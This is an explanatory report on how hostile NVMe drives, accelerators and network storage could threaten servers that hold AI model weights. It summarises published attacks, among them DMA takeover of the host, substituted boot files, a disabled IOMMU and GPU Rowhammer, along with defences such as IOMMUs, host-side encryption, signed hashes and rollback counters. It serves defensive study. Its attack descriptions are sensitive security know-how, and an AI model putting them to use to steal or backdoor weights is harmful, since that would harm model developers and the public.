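# Untrusted drives and accelerators in the hardware that holds AI model weights

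## What does a computer trust its devices to do, and where do model weights sit?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Producing them takes months of work and a great deal of computing, but they are stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers store these files and run the models on servers, which combine parts from many makers. A server's processor, main memory and operating system are together called the host. Drives, network cards and accelerators are among the devices that plug into the host. Drives store files. Accelerators are the chips (GPUs, or Google's TPUs) that do a model's arithmetic and hold its weights in their own memory while it runs.

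Computer security mostly deals with hostile programs and network attackers, and it tends to treat the devices inside a computer as part of what it is protecting. Wertenbroek and Dassatti (2024), in *Pandora's Box in Your SSD*, challenged this assumption by building a malicious storage drive and using it to take full control of computers running Linux and Windows. Whether such a device could do similar harm to a server that stores or runs a frontier AI model depends on what the server trusts each device to do and which devices hold the weights in readable form.

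### An ordinary read from a drive

When a program reads a file from an NVMe drive, a solid-state drive that uses the NVMe protocol, the request goes to the driver, the part of the operating system that communicates with one kind of device. The driver writes an entry into a queue in main memory, specifying which blocks to read from the drive and the address in main memory where the data should go. The processor then writes to a register on the drive, which is called ringing the doorbell, and is free to do other work.

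The drive's firmware (the software that runs inside a device, or on the motherboard below the operating system) then fetches the entry from main memory, reads the flash chips, and copies the data to the address in the entry. It writes a second entry into a completion queue and interrupts the processor. The driver reads this second entry, which marks the read as successful, and passes the data to the program.

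All this copying uses direct memory access (DMA), a device's ability to read and write memory without the processor handling each transfer. In an NVMe drive, unlike an older SATA drive, the DMA engine sits inside the drive, and Wertenbroek and Dassatti point out that the drive's controller fully controls it. The host therefore relies on the drive from the moment it rings the doorbell. It takes no part in the copying, and it learns the outcome from an entry that the drive wrote.

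The IOMMU is the standard hardware for limiting which parts of main memory each device can reach. It translates every address a device uses through a table that the operating system fills in. During an ordinary read from a drive, the table should cover the queues and the destination buffer, and an attempt to reach anything else causes a fault. Without an IOMMU, the drive can read and write all of main memory, including the operating system's memory.

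Even a correctly configured IOMMU has limits. It controls access by whole pages of memory, so a device can also reach unrelated data that shares a page with its buffer. It does not isolate devices in the same IOMMU group from each other, such as those behind one switch on PCIe, the high-speed connection between devices and host. It also checks addresses but not contents, so it would not stop a drive from putting the wrong bytes into the right buffer.

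### The path of the weights

The size of a model's weights explains much of the hardware around them. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. AMD's MI300X accelerator has 192 GB of memory. Five of them hold only 960 GB, so the weights alone need at least six. The text the model is working on needs additional memory.

Real models are in this range. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in an 805 GB file (about half a byte per parameter), and lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Spread over four accelerators, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took up 217 GB on each. The total, 868 GB, is larger than the file because every accelerator keeps its own copy of some weights and because the layout that suits the chips is less compact than the one on disk.

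Weights usually start in a file on a drive inside the server or on network storage, pass through main memory, and then cross PCIe to the accelerators. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured this on a training cluster with 504 GPUs. After a restart, reads from network storage rose first. The data collected in the operating system's file cache in main memory and was then copied to GPU memory. Saving a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model in training, sent roughly 1.3 TB from the whole cluster back along the same route to storage, though that figure includes data structures used in training as well as weights.

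The copy of a model in main memory can remain there after loading finishes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 16 GB model took about 11 seconds to start whether its file was on network or local storage, because the operating system had kept the file in main memory after the first load. With that cache emptied, the two kinds of storage differed nearly fourfold in speed. A much larger model may not stay in main memory, which is usually limited to about 1 TB according to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025). Still, a server can hold a model in main memory and on the accelerator at the same time, and a defender who considers only the accelerator would miss the copy in main memory.

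In a peer-to-peer transfer, data goes straight from one device to another without passing through main memory. NVIDIA's version lets the DMA engine in a drive or network card write directly into accelerator memory. The processor still sets up each transfer and specifies what to move, but it doesn't handle the data. This brings no benefit if the processor has to work on the data first, for example by decrypting weights. According to the guide, devices that support PCIe's address translation service may also no longer need the host's IOMMU for translation. Such a device stores translated addresses itself, so the host has to trust it to use them correctly.

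Weights can also reach a machine without passing through a drive. In one common form of training, some machines use the model to generate answers while others update its weights, and the new weights must be sent repeatedly to the machines generating answers. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) cut this transfer from 53 seconds to 7.2 for the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2, using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which is DMA between machines through their network cards. Zhu and colleagues copied DeepSeek-V4-Pro from running accelerators to others in the same rack in about a third of a second.

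This requires accelerator memory to be open to other hardware. NVIDIA describes RDMA as giving other PCIe devices "direct access to GPU memory", and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists network cards as able to read an accelerator's memory by DMA. This access is broader than what a drive needs for an ordinary read.

The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard through which operators control the server remotely, even when the operating system is down. It has no part in loading weights, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists it as one route by which an attacker could reach a GPU's settings without going through the host's operating system. Accelerators also contain their own management processors. According to a description quoted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,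 one on Nvidia's GPUs "has full access to everything in the GPU".

Few of these components need readable weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains that only the arithmetic does, because multiplying by a weight requires its actual value and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale. Every earlier step could in principle handle encrypted weights. If the accelerator decrypts them, the host only forwards data it cannot read, but if the host's processor does, main memory also holds readable weights.

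| Component | What it does with the weights | Does it need them readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Local drive or network storage | Keeps the file between loads | No |
| Network card | Brings the file in, or copies weights between servers | No |
| Processor and main memory | Receive the file and pass it on | Only if the processor decrypts or rearranges the weights |
| PCIe connection and switches | Carry weights to the accelerator | No |
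| Accelerator and its memory | Holds the weights and computes with them | Yes |
| Links between accelerators | Carry copies from one accelerator to another | No |
| Management controller | Nothing, but it can change the settings of hardware that does | No |

In practice, deployments fall well short of the right-hand column. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most deployed models run without hardware protection for data in use, so their weights cross PCIe unencrypted. The weights then stay readable in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, which may span millions of requests.

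### What a host takes on trust

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Linux has an official one, *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel documentation. Willy Tarreau wrote it and Linus Torvalds merged it in May 2026, according to the page's *History log* (2026). The kernel's developers assume that hardware follows its specification, which they take to include the isolation of DMA-capable devices. If a device breaks its specification and the driver then goes wrong, they treat the fault as an ordinary bug, not a security vulnerability, unless the driver's documentation promises resistance to hostile input. Attacks with DMA hardware are out of scope unless the administrator has configured a defence such as an IOMMU.

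This is more a division of labour than an oversight, since a kernel that supports thousands of devices cannot easily guarantee that it will withstand false data from all of them. Any defence against hostile devices therefore has to come from someone other than the kernel's developers.

Other threat models move the line. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, describe one that adds the host itself to the list of suspects. It belongs to confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps a workload's data secret from the operator of the machine it runs on. The malicious-peripheral threat model, which fits the hostile drive, does the reverse: the host is honest and a device attached to it may not be. Such a host ordinarily assumes five things about a device:

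1. **It touches only the memory it was given.** With no IOMMU in the way, a drive could read the operating system's memory during a routine file read.
2. **It returns data unaltered.** A drive could store one version of a program and hand back another.
3. **It follows the protocol.** A device could report a value outside the range its documentation allows, and the driver might act on it.
4. **It keeps secrets.** Wertenbroek and Dassatti's drive searched the photographs stored on it, using a small image-recognition model on its own processor.
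5. **It does its work correctly and without stopping.** A drive could shut down on a date its maker chose, or an accelerator could return the wrong answer to a multiplication.

A careful operator can do without much of this trust in a drive. The IOMMU restricts the drive's access to memory. Encrypting data on the host before it reaches the drive protects its secrecy, and a cryptographic check when the data is read back reveals changes. Backups help if the drive fails.

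Untrusted accelerators are harder to guard against than untrusted drives. An accelerator has to read the weights to multiply by them, so ordinary encryption cannot hide the weights from it. The host can check a file from a drive against a checksum it made earlier, but it has no such checksum for an accelerator's output, because that output is newly computed.

### How a device turns hostile, and what the attacker gains

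Some devices could be compromised at the factory. Wertenbroek and Dassatti imagine a government having a maker of drive controllers add dormant functions to its chips years before the government uses them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider hardware that someone swaps or tampers with on its way to the data centre, which leaves the buyer with the same problem. Inspection may not help much, because a drive with malicious hardware could show the host a genuine copy of its firmware while running something else.

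A device can also arrive uncompromised and be compromised later by a malicious firmware update. This attacker needs a way to install the update but no influence over the factory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* assumes an adversary who has access to the host and may replace a GPU's firmware. Attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded, is more promising in this case because there was once a good version of the firmware to compare with.

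The remaining possibility is that someone else's software makes a device misbehave without any tampering with its hardware or firmware. *GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrates this with Rowhammer, a fault in which rapid, repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. The attack gained the ability to read and write GPU memory at will. An IOMMU confined the compromised GPU to the host memory that its driver had shared with it, but the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. This may be the most worrying case for an operator who rents out accelerators, because the attacker could be a paying customer and an inspection of the hardware would find no tampering.

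The attacker's gain from a hostile device also varies. Stealing weights means copying them, so the owner's model keeps working as before and its behaviour doesn't reveal the theft. But the thief has to move a very large file out of the building. Encrypted weights are less useful to a thief, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could store them until the key leaks or the encryption fails.

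Altering weights means changing them in place, either to damage the model or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker wants it. The attacker does not have to move large amounts of data out of the building. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corruption, backdoors and the extraction of information as dangers of tampered accelerators.

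Taking over the host means controlling its operating system, as the hostile drive did. An attacker who does this can steal or alter weights, but both are also possible without it. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who could obtain weights while leaving the host's software intact, working from a neighbouring host, another accelerator in the same fabric, or a physical tap on the PCIe bus. In one of their tests, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model from captured accelerator memory in about eight hours. The test assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture and had a correct output to check against.

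Taking control of the host may not be enough to steal the weights. If only the accelerator can decrypt them, the attacker finds them encrypted in main memory and still has to get past the accelerator's own protections.

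## What did the hostile NVMe drive show?

Wertenbroek and Dassatti set out to build a hostile drive that an ordinary computer would accept as a normal one. They wrote that most research on NVMe security had looked at the host's software and drivers, and very little had treated the drive as the attacker. They used real hardware because an emulated drive could not show how a real motherboard and IOMMU would respond.

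Their drive is an eight-core Arm single-board computer that costs under $200. It runs Linux and the researchers' own drive firmware, and connects to the slot where an SSD would normally go. In one arrangement, the board relays data between the host and an ordinary SSD, so it has access to everything the host reads or writes. The host needs no new driver. It lists the board as a regular drive, under any model name the researchers choose, and stores files on it as usual.

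The board stands in for a drive with a hostile maker or hostile firmware. Anyone who opened the case would see that it isn't an SSD, but the comparison is fair in at least one respect, because commercial NVMe controllers also have several processor cores.

The test machine was a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 3900X processor and 64 GB of memory. Under Ubuntu 22.04.3, a version of Linux, the drive took 42 seconds to scan main memory and insert its own code into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under Windows 10 Enterprise, it took 11 seconds. The drive could then run any command with full privileges and open files on the computer's other drives as well as its own.

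### Control through memory

Both timed takeovers broke the first of the host's assumptions, that a device touches only the memory it was given. Neither needed a password or a mistake by a user. The drive used the direct memory access that every NVMe drive has. Without an IOMMU to restrict it, the drive had more access to physical memory than the computer's administrator, whose account Linux by default stops from reading that memory directly.

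A working IOMMU would have blocked this attack. Wertenbroek and Dassatti do not state how they configured the IOMMU for the timed runs, but it cannot have been confining the drive, because the drive found and changed the kernel in main memory. The 42 and 11 seconds therefore measure only how quickly a hostile drive can take over an unprotected machine.

### Control through files

The other attack does not require forbidden access to memory. Most consumer computers have a single drive, and it holds the operating system. In this experiment, the hostile drive gave Linux an altered version of a program that runs with full privileges during start-up. That broke the second assumption, that a drive returns data unaltered. An IOMMU does not prevent this because it checks only addresses.

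In a refined version, the drive supplied the altered program once and the genuine one on later reads. An investigator working on the host would have had trouble finding anything wrong, but reading the drive from a second computer would still have exposed the altered copy.

The drive also removed the IOMMU's protection by changing the copy of Linux stored on the drive. The next time the computer started, it ran without an IOMMU, and the drive could take over the computer through its memory. This is arguably the paper's most important result, because even a correctly set IOMMU depends on the operating system to switch it on, and here the operating system came from the device that the IOMMU was supposed to confine.

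Hibernation raises a similar problem because the computer writes the contents of its memory to the drive and loads them again when it wakes. Citing earlier forensic research, Wertenbroek and Dassatti argue that a hostile drive could read or change that copy regardless of the IOMMU, but they do not report testing this themselves.

Their other results concern the remaining three assumptions:

| Assumption about the drive | What the study found | Would an IOMMU prevent it? |
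|---|---|---|
| Touches only the memory it was given | The drive took control of Ubuntu and Windows 10 | Yes, while it is on |
| Returns data unaltered | The drive took control of Linux, and removed its IOMMU protection | No |
| Follows the protocol | Linux and Windows 10 reported an error when a supposed drive never became ready, but left it enabled | No, though it would limit what the device could reach |
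| Keeps secrets | The drive searched its stored photographs for chosen subjects | No |
| Works correctly and without stopping | The researchers describe drives that shut down, corrupt data or lock it for ransom | No |

In the photograph search, the board processed 1,000 new images in under ten minutes, and its power draw rose by about two watts. An ordinary SSD can draw more than ten watts when busy, so the increase might go unnoticed. Getting the results to an attacker is harder if the drive does not control the host. The researchers built a simple Wi-Fi link into their board and suggested a low-power radio for sending small items such as passwords and private keys.

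### The three minimum defences

Wertenbroek and Dassatti consider full protection against a rogue drive impossible. As a minimum defence against the attacks they describe, they list an IOMMU, Secure Boot, and encrypting data before it reaches the drive.

The IOMMU stops the takeover through memory, provided that it is on and that the drive cannot turn it off.

Before the operating system starts, Secure Boot makes the motherboard's firmware check the digital signatures of the kernel and the boot loader, which starts the operating system, so a drive cannot replace either with its own version. But most other programs and files have no signature to check, and Secure Boot does not normally cover the program that the hostile drive altered. Secure Boot can also be inconvenient because, by default, it blocks kernel modules that lack a trusted signature, which can include closed-source GPU drivers.

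Encryption on the host is the strongest protection for the files. The drive receives only encrypted data, so it cannot recognise the operating system, search the photographs or substitute a working program of its own. Wertenbroek and Dassatti judge that this makes many of their attacks almost impossible. The drive can still destroy or corrupt what it holds, so they also recommend ordinary backups.

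The built-in encryption sold with many SSDs protects data from a thief who steals the drive, but not from a hostile drive. The drive's own controller encrypts the data and holds the keys, so a hostile controller can read everything. Putting a genuine self-encrypting SSD behind the hostile board would not help either, because the data passes through the board unencrypted.

Wertenbroek and Dassatti report that encrypting on the host reduces a drive to 50–80% of its original performance, and say this is why people don't generally do it. This is a rough figure whose sources include tests by two technology news sites, a company's engineering blog and an anonymous Reddit post.

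Newer hardware also reduces the overhead of encryption. Microsoft's *Announcing hardware-accelerated BitLocker* (Sosnowski, 2025) describes a version of Windows disk encryption that runs on a dedicated part of the processor chip and still encrypts data before it reaches the NVMe drive. In Microsoft's own tests, speed approached that of an unencrypted drive, and the work took about 70% fewer processor cycles than encryption in software. The feature needs new chips, starting with Intel's Core Ultra Series 3, so older computers still have the full overhead.

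Two difficulties remain even if encryption adds no overhead. A computer has to decrypt its operating system before it can run it, so the decryption software and the key must come from somewhere other than the suspect drive. If the drive stores the key protected by a passphrase, it can try passphrases for years.

The other difficulty is that ordinary disk encryption hides data without proving that it is current and intact, so a drive can return a damaged or outdated block. Wertenbroek and Dassatti point to D-Shield, a research design, as a promising answer. According to *CertiFlash* (2026), a study of how to prove drive firmware correct, D-Shield moves both encryption and integrity checks to the processor, so the host no longer has to trust the drive's firmware for either.

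### Earlier hostile devices

Researchers had studied hostile peripherals before 2024. In *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch*, Angel, Wahby and colleagues (2015) dealt with USB devices, which can carry malware or pose as a keyboard and type commands. They traced the problem to "the implicit assumption that hardware is inherently trustworthy". Their threat model allowed a USB device to break the specification in any way, and assumed that the host's operating system could be buggy but not malicious.

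The Cinch defence treats a USB device as if it were an unknown computer on a network. The device connects to a separate virtual machine, and everything it sends to the protected machine passes through a checkpoint that can inspect, change or drop it. Cinch added less than 3 milliseconds of delay and cut the top USB transfer speed by 38%, from 3.4 to 2.1 gigabits per second.

A checkpoint of this kind is good at catching malformed messages, which matters because more than half of the recorded vulnerabilities in USB drivers came from mishandling transfers that broke the specification. It would do much less against the altered program in the 2024 study. If a drive returns the wrong file in a valid reply, the checkpoint can't detect the change unless it already knows what the file should contain.

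Cinch relied on an IOMMU to keep USB hardware away from the rest of memory. In *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues tested how well operating systems used that protection. They built a fake network card that worked as a real one and connected it to computers with the IOMMU on. On macOS, the card read private network traffic that the computer had already decrypted and took full control of the machine. On FreeBSD, it could read other network cards' traffic. On Linux, it could read data passing between programs on the same machine, and it bypassed the IOMMU altogether by abusing PCIe's address translation service.

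The IOMMU hardware worked as designed, but operating systems used it in a way that exposed more memory than the card needed. macOS, for example, used one table of permitted memory for all devices, so any memory exposed to one device was exposed to all of them.

Many computers did not use an IOMMU for protection. Of the operating systems that Markettos and colleagues surveyed, only macOS turned it on by default. Windows used it only for an optional security feature in its Enterprise edition, and even then left most of the main system's memory exposed.

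*Thunderclap* therefore anticipated much of what the hostile drive did through memory. Its threat model already included firmware attacks on devices inside the case, and it noted that NVMe drives share data with the host through structures similar to those a network card uses. The 2024 study mainly added a device that also stores the host's files.

Manufacturers responded mainly to the danger of external devices that a stranger could plug in. Microsoft accepted in 2018 that DMA attacks were within its threat model, and began using the IOMMU against devices connected through Thunderbolt, a high-speed external port. Intel made a similar change in Linux and disabled the address translation service. In lecture slides also titled *Thunderclap*, Watson (2025), one of the original researchers, credits the work with changes to the USB4 specification. He also notes the odd consequence that computers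 now trust Thunderbolt devices less than devices inside the case. An internal NVMe drive is therefore one of the more trusted devices.

### Have the defaults improved?

Ubuntu turned on Intel's IOMMU by default in January 2022, but reversed the decision a few months later in *disable Intel DMA remapping by default* because of graphics problems. Richard Hughes objected in the discussion that a malicious Thunderbolt device could now read all of a laptop's memory.

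Wertenbroek and Dassatti cite this reversal as evidence that little had changed since *Thunderclap*. But Ubuntu had already turned the protection back on by the time their paper appeared. Righi (2024) argued for this in *enable Intel DMA remapping by default*, partly because the main Linux kernel already enabled it. Righi's bug report shows that the change went into the kernel for Ubuntu 24.04 in March 2024, eight months before the paper.

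The first serious complaint about the default came from users whose screens flickered. Kao, in *Random flickering with Intel i915*, proposed exempting the affected families of Intel graphics chips. Ubuntu released that fix in early 2025 and this time left the IOMMU on by default for other devices. These changes all concern Intel processors, so they would not have altered the result on the AMD machine in the study.

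Other versions of Ubuntu have had different settings. In April 2026, *Disable IOMMU Passthrough by default* (Whitfield, 2026) proposed that one Ubuntu kernel for Google's cloud stop using passthrough by default, because it prevented some machines from starting. In this mode, devices use physical memory addresses directly, without the IOMMU's usual restrictions. Developers had made it the default to work around an earlier fault. An administrator who needs the protection should probably check each kernel rather than rely on the distribution's name. Under Linux's official threat model, this is also the administrator's job.

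Windows still focuses on external devices. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes a feature that blocks an external device from using DMA until someone signs in, unless the device's driver supports memory isolation. The feature turns on automatically where the motherboard's firmware supports it, but takes effect only after Windows has loaded. Microsoft's own NVMe driver supports isolation, so Windows can confine an internal drive even though the feature isn't designed for internal drives. Newer Surface business computers also shut down and wipe their memory if they detect tampering with the removable SSD.

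Before the operating system loads, the host depends on the motherboard for protection against malicious devices, and some motherboards have failed to provide it. The CERT Coordination Center (2025) reported in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* that some boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI reported DMA protection as active when they had failed to start the IOMMU properly. An owner who checked the setting would have had no reason to suspect a problem, yet a malicious PCIe device could read or change memory before the operating system loaded. Researchers at Riot Games found the fault, and manufacturers began releasing corrected firmware. The server maker Supermicro was not affected, but the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo was still unknown in late December 2025.

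Trust in the drive's own firmware has changed less. Srinivasan, in the 2025 survey *Security and Forensics*, finds that most systems trust device firmware implicitly and that start-up checks often don't cover it. Some new research still relies on that trust. *SxSSD* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls the operating system but that the drive runs its firmware correctly. That is reasonable for a design meant to protect data from a compromised host, but the design gives no protection if the drive itself is hostile.

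It has become easier to build a drive like the one in the study. In a reply to the patch series *NVMe PCI endpoint target driver*, Busch (2025) accepted code for Linux 6.14 that lets a suitable board act as an NVMe drive. The code is harmless and useful for development and testing, but with it a researcher no longer has to write the ordinary part of a drive's firmware from scratch.

### How far the results reach

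The study shows that a drive can take over a computer, but it is weaker evidence about how many computers are at risk. Wertenbroek and Dassatti report times for only one desktop and report no trial against a machine with all three defences in place. Their claim that most systems lack these defences rests on the *Thunderclap* survey and a few examples of default settings, some of which were already out of date.

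They did not find a hostile drive on the market either, and they say that with so little research, it is hard to know whether any exist. There is a precedent in older hardware. Srinivasan cites Kaspersky's discovery that the Equation Group, a hacking group, could reprogram the firmware of hard disks from major manufacturers and create hidden storage areas on them. This shows that a capable attacker has thought drive firmware worth the effort, though hiding data on a disk falls far short of taking over the host through memory.

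A correctly configured IOMMU does not prevent the takeovers through stored files, but they work under narrower conditions than the timed ones. The hostile drive must hold an operating system in a form it can read, and the researchers demonstrated these takeovers only on Linux. If the drive holds only data and the server boots from somewhere else, the drive has no operating system to alter, though it could still search or corrupt the data.

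## Does the finding apply to the drives that store model weights?

A server that runs AI models often has a small boot drive for its operating system and keeps large files, such as weights, on other drives or network storage. The 2024 study applies most directly to the boot drive. A drive that holds only weights has no program for the host to run, as long as the weights are in a format that cannot contain code (some older formats can).

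The boot drive may therefore be more dangerous to the weights than the drives that store them. Like the drive in the study, a hostile boot drive could take over its host and then read the weights on other drives once the host had decrypted them. Encrypting the weights offers limited protection if the operator leaves the boot drive unprotected.

Whether the finding applies to drives that hold weights depends on which assumption about the drive is involved. The host can largely stop relying on the drive to keep data secret and return it unaltered. It is harder for the host to stop relying on the drive to access memory properly, follow the protocol and stay available.

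### Hiding the weights from the drive

A drive can store the weights without decrypting them, so the host can encrypt them before writing and keep the key. LUKS, the standard disk encryption in Linux, encrypts each sector (usually 512 or 4,096 bytes) separately, normally with a cipher mode called AES-XTS. This mode mixes each sector's position into the encryption, so identical data in two sectors is encrypted differently.

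The key has to stay out of the drive, which rules out relying on a drive's built-in encryption. Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026), in *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives*, tested 38 self-encrypting drives of the kind sold for desktops and laptops. They found firmware faults that affected the correctness of the encryption, and one random-number interface whose output was not random enough. Twelve other drives they had collected offered only password protection with no encryption, and they repeatedly found such drives marketed as encrypting. They looked for mistakes and excluded deliberate tampering, so a hostile drive could be considerably worse.

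*Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption* (2018) reported that encryption on the host caused an almost negligible loss of speed on SATA drives, visible only when writing. But SATA drives manage about 500 MB/s in practice, while the latest NVMe drives can exceed 10 GB/s. Brož and colleagues call software encryption a significant bottleneck at that speed.

The best current measurements come from Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, a storage system for cloud customers who trust neither the cloud provider nor its drives. They first measured the standard Linux tools in an ordinary virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Encryption reduced the read speed from 13.4 to 10.3 GB/s, or to 77%. This is near the top of the 50–80% range that Wertenbroek and Dassatti gave, and the evidence for it is much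 better.

Much of the performance loss comes from how the operating system combines encryption with moving the data, including extra copies and switches between programs and the kernel. The cipher itself is not the main obstacle. *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs*, a 2024 set of Linux patches, more than doubled the cipher's speed on several recent server processors. Biggers (2025), a Linux kernel developer, later measured 35.2 GB/s on a single thread of a newer AMD server chip, well above what one drive can deliver.

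CVM-Store avoids much of this by decrypting one piece of data while the drive is still transferring others. Using one processor core, it read large files at within 1–19% of the drive's raw speed while also protecting against altered and outdated data. It is a research system, but even the standard tools would add only about 18 seconds to reading DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 805 GB file from a drive this fast. An operator who loads a model once and runs it for weeks would hardly notice. The slowdown no longer seems a good reason to leave weights unencrypted on a drive.

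Encryption protects only the copy on the drive, so the host still needs an IOMMU to stop the drive from accessing the key and the decrypted weights in main memory.

### Checking that the weights are the right ones

Ordinary disk encryption doesn't reveal changes to the data. AES-XTS produces exactly as many bytes as it receives, which leaves no room for a code to detect them. A drive without the key can't choose new values for the weights, because any encrypted data it changes decrypts to meaningless numbers. It can still damage the model this way, and the host may load the damaged weights without warning.

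A cryptographic hash closes this gap. It is a short fingerprint of a file, and with a sound hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer computes the hash when the weights are finished. The server computes it again when loading them and rejects the file if the hashes differ.

The expected hash must come from somewhere other than the drive, or a hostile drive could supply altered weights and a hash that matches them. A digital signature makes it easier to provide a hash the server can trust. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and any server with the corresponding public key can confirm who signed it, even if the signature comes from the same drive as the weights. The signature should also cover the configuration files and code that come with the model.

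Computing a single hash over a very large file is slow. SHA-256 ran at about 1 GB/s in Sommer and colleagues' tests, and at that speed hashing DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take roughly 13 minutes. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, lets many processor cores share the work. The developer hashes each small block of the file, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single hash represents the whole file. The server can then check each block individually as it arrives.

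Weights suit this method well because a developer writes them once and then only reads them, so a finished model needs only one hash tree. A database would have to update its tree after every change. Linux has a standard tool, dm-verity, that does this for data that doesn't change. The table gives the read speeds that Sommer and colleagues measured in an ordinary virtual machine, and the last column applies them to the 805 GB file.

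| Protection on the host | Hides the data? | Detects changes? | Read speed | Time for 805 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 13.4 GB/s | 60 seconds |
| LUKS with AES-XTS | Yes | No | 10.3 GB/s | 78 seconds |
| LUKS with AEGIS-128, a newer cipher that does both jobs at once | Yes | Yes | 8.1 GB/s | 99 seconds |
| LUKS with AES-XTS and SHA-256 | Yes | Yes | 5.9 GB/s | 136 seconds |
| dm-verity | No | Yes | 3.4 GB/s | 235 seconds |

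Detecting changes to data adds more overhead than encrypting it. With AES-XTS and SHA-256, processor use rose from 26% to 74%. *Hazel* (2025), which describes a design for protecting storage on other machines, reports even higher overheads for the standard Linux tools, at 50% with ciphers that encrypt and detect changes in one step and 80% with methods that use two separate steps. This is partly because Linux keeps the check codes in separate sectors, which requires additional reads. Hazel stores them in a small metadata area that NVMe provides beside each block.

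Four minutes is tolerable for a server that loads a model occasionally, but it is a burden for a service that starts and stops copies of a model to follow demand, so the operator of such a service has a reason to skip the check. Checking a boot drive with dm-verity takes much less time. A 10 GB operating system would take about three seconds to read, and the hash tree would cover the ordinary programs that Secure Boot normally leaves unchecked.

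The host has to check the same copy of the data that it uses. The drive in the 2024 study could return different versions on different reads, so a host that verified a file and then read it again for loading could load a version it had not checked.

A valid hash also proves only that the file matches the one the developer signed. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the developer would sign it along with everything else. The check happens when the weights are loaded, so it doesn't detect later changes to them in accelerator memory.

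### Old versions, lost data and access patterns

An outdated file can pass all of these checks. Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a model and releases a corrected version. A hostile drive could keep the earlier version and return it instead, and that version's encryption and signature would still be valid. Sommer and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for building CVM-Store.

CVM-Store's remedy is a counter that only goes up, which a trusted service keeps outside the drive. CVM-Store writes the counter's value into the stored data and checks that value against the counter when reading. Contacting the service after every write would be slow, so CVM-Store groups the updates, at intervals of 1 to 281 milliseconds in the tests. A shorter interval reduces how much recent work a hostile drive can undo but slows the system down.

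Finished weights probably don't need this machinery, because they rarely change. The operator can tell each server the hash of the version it should load, and an older file then fails the check even though its signature is valid. Training checkpoints are harder because a new one appears regularly and the newest is the one that matters, so a counter is more useful for them.

Backups, preferably on drives from a different maker, are still the defence against a drive that destroys or withholds data. They work better for weights than for most data because the files don't change. If a deployed model is backed up, losing its drive interrupts its use but doesn't destroy the model. A developer who loses a checkpoint may have to repeat some computing. Brož and colleagues add that anyone, including ransomware, can set a password on an unconfigured self-encrypting drive and lock it. The standard for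 these drives has an extension that blocks this, but the owner has to configure it properly, even if they never intended to use the drive's encryption.

The drive also handles every request, so it can record which blocks the host reads and when. Its maker could use this record to estimate a model's size and work out when the operator loads or replaces the model. Loading normally reads the entire file, so the record contains very little information about the values of the weights. This is a minor leak for most operators, but a developer who wants to hide the timing of a training run may care about it.

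### Memory and the protocol

A data drive inside a server is much like the drive in the study on the other two assumptions, and the host depends on an IOMMU to confine it. Some fast storage programs save time by controlling the drive themselves instead of going through the kernel's driver. *Host Management of NVM Express Exported NVM Subsystems in PCIe SSDs* (Prewitt, Kulkarni and Allison, 2025), a set of slides by engineers at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, compares two Linux frameworks that allow this. The older one, UIO, has "no notion of IOMMU protection". The newer one, VFIO, is meant to run such programs more securely. Two servers with the same drive and the same motherboard settings could therefore differ in how well they confine the drive.

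Programs of this kind also tend to assume that the drive follows the protocol. Sommer and colleagues found this assumption in the existing frameworks, although a malicious controller could corrupt the shared queues or drop and reorder requests. They hardened the driver by checking each completion entry and the bounds of its values, and by keeping sensitive information out of the memory shared with the drive. Cinch takes a similar approach, but it runs its checks in a separate virtual machine rather than inside the driver.

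### Storage on another machine

When the drives are in another machine, their DMA engines reach that machine's memory, not the host's. The host instead relies on its own network card and the network between the two machines. NVMe over Fabrics extends the NVMe protocol across this network, often using RDMA for speed.

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) studied its security in *NeVerMore* and tested attacks on the two most popular implementations. An attacker with an ordinary user account on one of the two connected machines could access blocks on the remote drive without authorisation and manipulate the data that others stored or loaded. Other attacks slowed the storage down or disconnected it. The researchers assumed that the attacker shared the physical network card with the storage software, and that virtualisation was not used to divide the card between users.

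This differs from the malicious-peripheral threat model because the attacker was another user, not the drive, and the weaknesses were in RDMA. IPsec, a standard method of encrypting network traffic, stopped an attacker who controlled a different machine on the network, but not a local user, who could send data through the same protected link without its keys.

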